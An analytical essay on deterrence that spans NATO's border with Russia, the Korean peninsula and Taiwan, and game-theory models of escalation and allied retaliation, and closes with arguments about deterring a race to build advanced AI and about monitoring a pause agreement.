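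NATO's land border has held during the war in Ukraine. NATO countries sent weapons but no armies to Ukraine, which is not a member, and Russia avoided openly attacking the Polish depots that the weapons passed through. The limits in the air are less clear. In September 2025, about 20 Russian drones entered Poland, and allied fighters shot some of them down. Nine days later, three Russian jets spent 12 minutes in Estonian airspace. NATO's response showed some resolve, but shooting down a drone is much easier than going to war over an Estonian town.

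It is hard to say which way power is shifting. In June 2025 NATO members set a target of spending 5 per cent of GDP on defence and related needs by 2035. That October, the United States announced that it would not replace a brigade leaving Romania. If Russia means to attack, both changes give it a reason to do so early, while American forces are thinner and European forces have not yet grown. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026, so each side's future arsenal is now harder to predict.

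### How Korea fits into the larger rivalry

These confrontations also affect each other. The treaty that Russia and North Korea signed in 2024 requires each to give military help if another country invades its partner. North Korea has sent more than 10,000 soldiers to help drive Ukrainian forces out of Russia's Kursk region. The North's army now has experience of a modern war and some Russian technology, which makes the balance on the peninsula harder to judge.

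China's interests in Korea partly concern Taiwan. Before South Korea's 2025 election, the university president Chan Young Bang argued in Daily NK, a news site about North Korea, that China wants stability on the peninsula, less American influence in the region and a South Korea that stays out of any conflict over Taiwan. In one of Bang's scenarios, Trump sends more forces and holds larger exercises, and China responds by encouraging North Korean provocations and moving closer to Pyongyang and Moscow. In 2026 Trump cut back the exercises instead, but Xi still promised Kim "firm support". American military pressure in Korea therefore cannot be the only reason for that support.

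The American garrison in South Korea is the most direct link between the Korean standoff and the wider rivalry. Under a policy called "strategic flexibility", Washington could send troops from the garrison to a crisis elsewhere, such as one over Taiwan, leaving fewer in Korea to deter the North.

### One reserve and two crises

International Policy Digest's *One Spark, Two Fires* compares simultaneous crises over Taiwan and Korea to a fork in chess, where one piece attacks two others and the opponent can save only one. The article argues that China and North Korea would not need a joint plan, because either could exploit a crisis the other had started. It is an opinion piece and offers no evidence that either government intends to do this.

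Suppose China and North Korea each value a successful attack at 100, the status quo at 60 and a failed attack at 0. An attack fails only if American reinforcements arrive, so each government holds back if it thinks the chance of their arriving is above 40 per cent. The United States has one reserve force, which can go to Taiwan or Korea but not both.

If the reserve always goes to the first crisis, neither China nor North Korea wants to start one. But if China attacks anyway and the reserve leaves for Taiwan, North Korea can attack without facing it. The fork therefore works only if one of them attacks first, which is too risky unless the attacker expects its partner to draw the reserve away. The chess analogy is weak here because one player controls a forking piece and gains whatever it captures, whereas in this case one government would face the reserve and the other would benefit.

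The United States can also discourage the second attack by hiding the reserve's location. If North Korea thinks the reserve is equally likely to be in either place, attacking is worth 50 on average and North Korea holds back. This stops working if the status quo becomes less bearable. If its value falls to 45, each government must see more than a 55 per cent chance of facing the reserve to be deterred, and one reserve cannot provide that in two places.

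*Information Structure of Defection Decisions in a Colonel Blotto Model of Deterrence* (Mott, Grimsman and Paarporn, 2026) gives a similar rule for the Colonel Blotto game, in which two generals divide their troops between battlefields. In this version, attacking soldiers can refuse to fight if they think capture is too likely. Each defender can capture one attacker, and the attackers win a battlefield if any of them gets through.

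For example, suppose one attacker is heading for the left battlefield and another for the right, and both defenders are on the left. If the attackers know how the defenders are divided but not where they themselves are going, each sees a 50 per cent chance of capture. If neither will accept a risk above 40 per cent, both refuse to attack. If they learn their destinations, the one going right knows he will face no defenders and attacks, so the extra information hurts the defending side.

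Giving attackers more information can also help the defender. Suppose four attackers face two defenders, and each attacker will accept up to a 60 per cent chance of capture. Three attackers are assigned to the left, where both defenders are, and one to the right. If they don't know their assignments, all four see a 50 per cent chance of capture, so they attack and win both battlefields. If they do know, the three on the left see a 67 per cent chance and refuse to attack.

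Mott and colleagues prove that if soldiers accept less risk than the ratio of defenders to attackers, the defender does better when the soldiers do not know their destinations. Otherwise, the defender does at least as well when they do know. Mott and colleagues also consider soldiers who know only the odds with which each general chooses a plan. Some of those games have no equilibrium, because one general always has a reason to change plans.

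Governments are only loosely comparable to soldiers who desert, but the rule fits the example of the reserve. If a 40 per cent chance of facing the reserve is enough to deter an attack, secrecy protects both fronts. If deterrence takes a 55 per cent chance, the United States would do better to commit itself openly to one front, because secrecy would protect neither.

### Two ladders at once

Garg extends the escalation ladder to several theatres. On each turn a player must choose one theatre and climb there. Whoever makes the last move wins, unlike in the single-ladder game. This rule makes the mathematics much easier, but it counts the final step into nuclear war as a victory.

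If players can climb one or two rungs at a time in either of two theatres, the winner depends on the remainders when each theatre's distance from nuclear use, in rungs, is divided by 3. The player to move loses if the remainders are equal and wins if they differ.

| Rungs left in the two theatres | Remainders | Player to move |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 7 | 1 and 1 | Loses |
| 4 and 8 | 1 and 2 | Wins by climbing one rung in the second theatre |

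A climb of one or two rungs always changes a theatre's remainder, so a player who faces equal remainders has to make them unequal. The opponent can then make them equal again by climbing in the theatre with the larger remainder. This continues until no rungs are left and the player who first faced equal remainders cannot move. If a theatre has a different limit on each climb, the divisor is that limit plus one. Garg concludes that neither the total distance from nuclear use nor the most dangerous theatre determines who wins.

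A second theatre can also save a player who would lose in the first. A player who must move with 4 rungs left on a single ladder loses, but if another theatre has 8 rungs left, that player can move there instead, which works like the extra pass in the earlier game.

The theorem fails when the player who makes the last crossing loses. Garg gives the example of two theatres that are each one rung from nuclear use. The player to move can win by crossing the threshold in one theatre, which leaves the opponent to make the final crossing in the other. The theorem predicts that this player will lose, because the remainders are equal. By Garg's solution for this version, a player who faces theatres 4 and 7 rungs from nuclear use now wins too, by climbing one rung in the nearer theatre.

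Even in this version, the winner may already have used nuclear weapons in one theatre. It would be more realistic if the first player to cross anywhere lost. Nobody would then choose to cross, so each ladder would effectively be one rung shorter, and a player with no safe move left would lose. For two theatres with the same step limit, comparing remainders works again under this rule, and the player who faces 4 and 7 now loses. Changing what counts as losing can therefore change the winner, even if the forces and distances stay the same. If players may also pass, nobody has to lose, just as on a single ladder.

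Garg reports that no similar formula exists for three players, such as the United States, Russia and China, because the result depends on who sides with whom. Garg takes this as formal support for the view that a three-way rivalry is harder to analyse and plausibly less stable. The lack of a formula supports only the claim about analysis, because three governments could be hard to model and still have good reasons to avoid war.

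### When allies vote on retaliation

An alliance faces a different problem, because its members may disagree about whether to retaliate. This problem has become more pressing in Europe, where governments are discussing what they would do with less American protection. In *Collective deterrence as a classification problem*, Aambø (2026) imagines four countries that jointly own a deterrent and vote on whether to use it. No such coalition exists today, and American nuclear weapons in Europe remain under American control.

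Aambø compared seven ways of weighting the votes under 14 sets of assumptions about the members' resolve and their risk of error. The scores measured how well each system separated real attacks from false alarms, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Equal votes did best, averaging 0.93, and a single decider did worst, averaging 0.72. The best threshold was usually two votes out of four, which Aambø calls a majority, though it is exactly half.

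The next table uses one of these sets of assumptions, in which each member would vote to retaliate after 85 per cent of real attacks and 5 per cent of false alarms.

| Votes needed | Retaliates after a real attack | Retaliates after a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One country decides alone | 85% | 5% |
| Any one of four | 99.9% | 18.5% |
| Two of four | 98.8% | 1.4% |
| Three of four | 89.0% | 0.05% |
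| All four | 52.2% | 0.0006% |

Requiring two votes scores best because Aambø's measure treats a failure to retaliate and a mistaken retaliation as equally bad. With nuclear weapons, a mistaken retaliation could be far worse. Requiring a third vote cuts the risk of a mistake by a factor of nearly 30, and retaliation after a real attack is still 89 per cent likely. If Healey was right that a 5 per cent chance of retaliation was enough to deter the Soviet Union, even a threat that required a unanimous vote would be credible enough.

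The figures also assume that members make mistakes independently, which Aambø admits is highly unlikely. Allies share intelligence, and if all four relied on the same faulty satellite, their votes would be no safer than a single member's.

### Could the threat of sabotage restrain an AI race?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that deterrence could also restrain the race to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. According to the paper, a government that tried to build it alone would threaten every other government's survival, because it might either dominate them or lose control of the system. Its rivals would therefore sabotage the project, and a government that expected this would not try. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the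 Cold War.

"Superintelligence Strategy" describes an escalation ladder that starts with spying and moves up through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and missile strikes on data centres to wider hostilities. The paper argues that a large AI project would be very hard to protect. A data centre deep underground could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and hackers or disloyal staff could still damage it. To keep deterrence stable, the paper recommends that governments agree on what the rungs mean, build data centres far from cities and allow inspections, so that nobody attacks a harmless commercial service by mistake.

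North Korea's bomb is an awkward precedent for deterring rivals with threats of attack, because fear of a wider war kept the United States from striking Yongbyon in 1994. A threat by China or the United States to bomb the other's data centres may be even harder to believe, because both can retaliate with nuclear weapons. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that deterrence could prevent a race to AGI but risks military escalation.

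Covert sabotage is easier to believe, but it is a poor way to show resolve. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training an AI system is unpredictable enough to hide many cyberattacks. That helps an attacker who wants to delay a rival. But if the rival blames a software fault, it learns nothing about the attacker's resolve and restarts the training.

A different objection is that the prize is too large for deterrence to work. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that countries will race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, even if they think it could destroy everyone. Its reason is that the first country to build AGI would dominate the others. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) gives a mathematical version of this argument.

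Suppose AGI has a 50 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in which each country loses 1,000, whoever deploys it. If AGI is safe, the first country to deploy it gains 100 and the other gets nothing. Deploying first is worth −450 on average, and coming second is worth −500. Both countries would prefer that nobody deployed it, but each would rather be first than second. The size of the catastrophe makes no difference to that choice, because a larger one lowers both values equally.

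The argument assumes that the rival will deploy AGI whatever happens. If the rival is less than 90 per cent likely to do so, waiting is better than deploying first. If the catastrophe would mean a loss of 10,000, waiting is better whenever that chance is below 99 per cent, so a greater danger does encourage restraint. Tan replies that once a race has begun, each side should expect the other to continue. But sabotage is meant to change that expectation. In the first example, a government with a more than 10 per cent chance of stopping its rival's project would do better to wait, provided that the sabotage did not start a war.

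Tan also proposes sharing the prize. If each country were sure of receiving half, neither would gain by being first. But the winner would have to keep its promise to share after becoming much stronger, which is the same commitment problem that has blocked North Korean disarmament.

### How much could the winner gain?

Fearon thinks both arguments exaggerate what the winner could do, because nuclear weapons make even a country as poor as North Korea very dangerous to invade. A country with advanced AI could overcome a rival's nuclear weapons only by destroying almost all of them in a first strike or by having a nearly perfect defence against them.

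Both are hard to achieve and impossible to test realistically. If a disarming strike depended on 1,000 independent steps, each 99.9 per cent reliable, it would succeed only 37 per cent of the time. The target could also add decoys, hide more weapons and disconnect its command systems from outside networks.

Such defences might come too late. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that governments usually take a very long time to modify strategic weapons, so faster science could expose weaknesses before anyone fixed them. The political scientist Karl Mueller argues that a government might attack because it feared its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage, even if that fear was mistaken.

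### Fast and hidden progress

A race for advanced AI does not fit the Korean conditions well. Satellites can count missile silos, but they cannot see the private code and data that contain much of the progress in AI. Governments have not agreed on a line that a project must not cross. A lead could grow within months, and nobody has openly tested how a nuclear power would respond to an attack on its data centres. These problems do not cancel nuclear deterrence if Fearon is right, but they give governments more chances to misjudge each other.

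Intelligence agencies would have to warn of breakthroughs without raising too many false alarms. Suppose a rival is close to a decisive breakthrough in 5 per cent of years. The agencies warn of 80 per cent of real breakthroughs but raise a false alarm in 20 per cent of the other years. Only about one warning in six would be correct, and a government that acted on every warning would mostly attack projects that posed no immediate danger.

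Sarah Kreps, another political scientist, therefore argues that a faster and more open race could be safer than a long period in which nobody knows how far along the others are. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger, because competitors cut corners on safety. He predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people, while Kreps expected AGI in 15 to 30 years. Progress since then has been much closer to Brundage's timetable. Kreps's case also depends on openness, and a government that thinks it can win has little reason to show its rivals how close it is.

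The race could also make the existing confrontations more dangerous. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that a race will raise the chance that a crisis over the island becomes a war.

An agreement to pause AI development would face a time limit. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models two countries that stop developing more capable AI and monitor each other. Each must be able to detect a secret project and respond before it succeeds. But both keep adding computing power during the pause, so a country that cheats later can advance faster. In Gan's example, the trailing country would need 12 months to catch up secretly if it started when the pause began, but fewer than 6 if it started two years later.

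As this time shrinks, the countries have to spend more on monitoring. After 18.9 months, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth, so they can no longer sustain cooperation. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the limit to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. These numbers come from an illustrative scenario, not estimates of either country's real abilities.

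Monitoring also needs to be backed by a credible response to cheating. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that leaders might be unwilling to use force against a country that cheats, but adds that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI projects would probably also be willing to enforce the rules.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a five-year pause, nearly twice as long as Gan's agreement lasts when monitoring costs half as much. Limiting new computing power as well as new AI systems would stop a secret project from getting faster each month, but both countries would then have to let inspectors count their chips.
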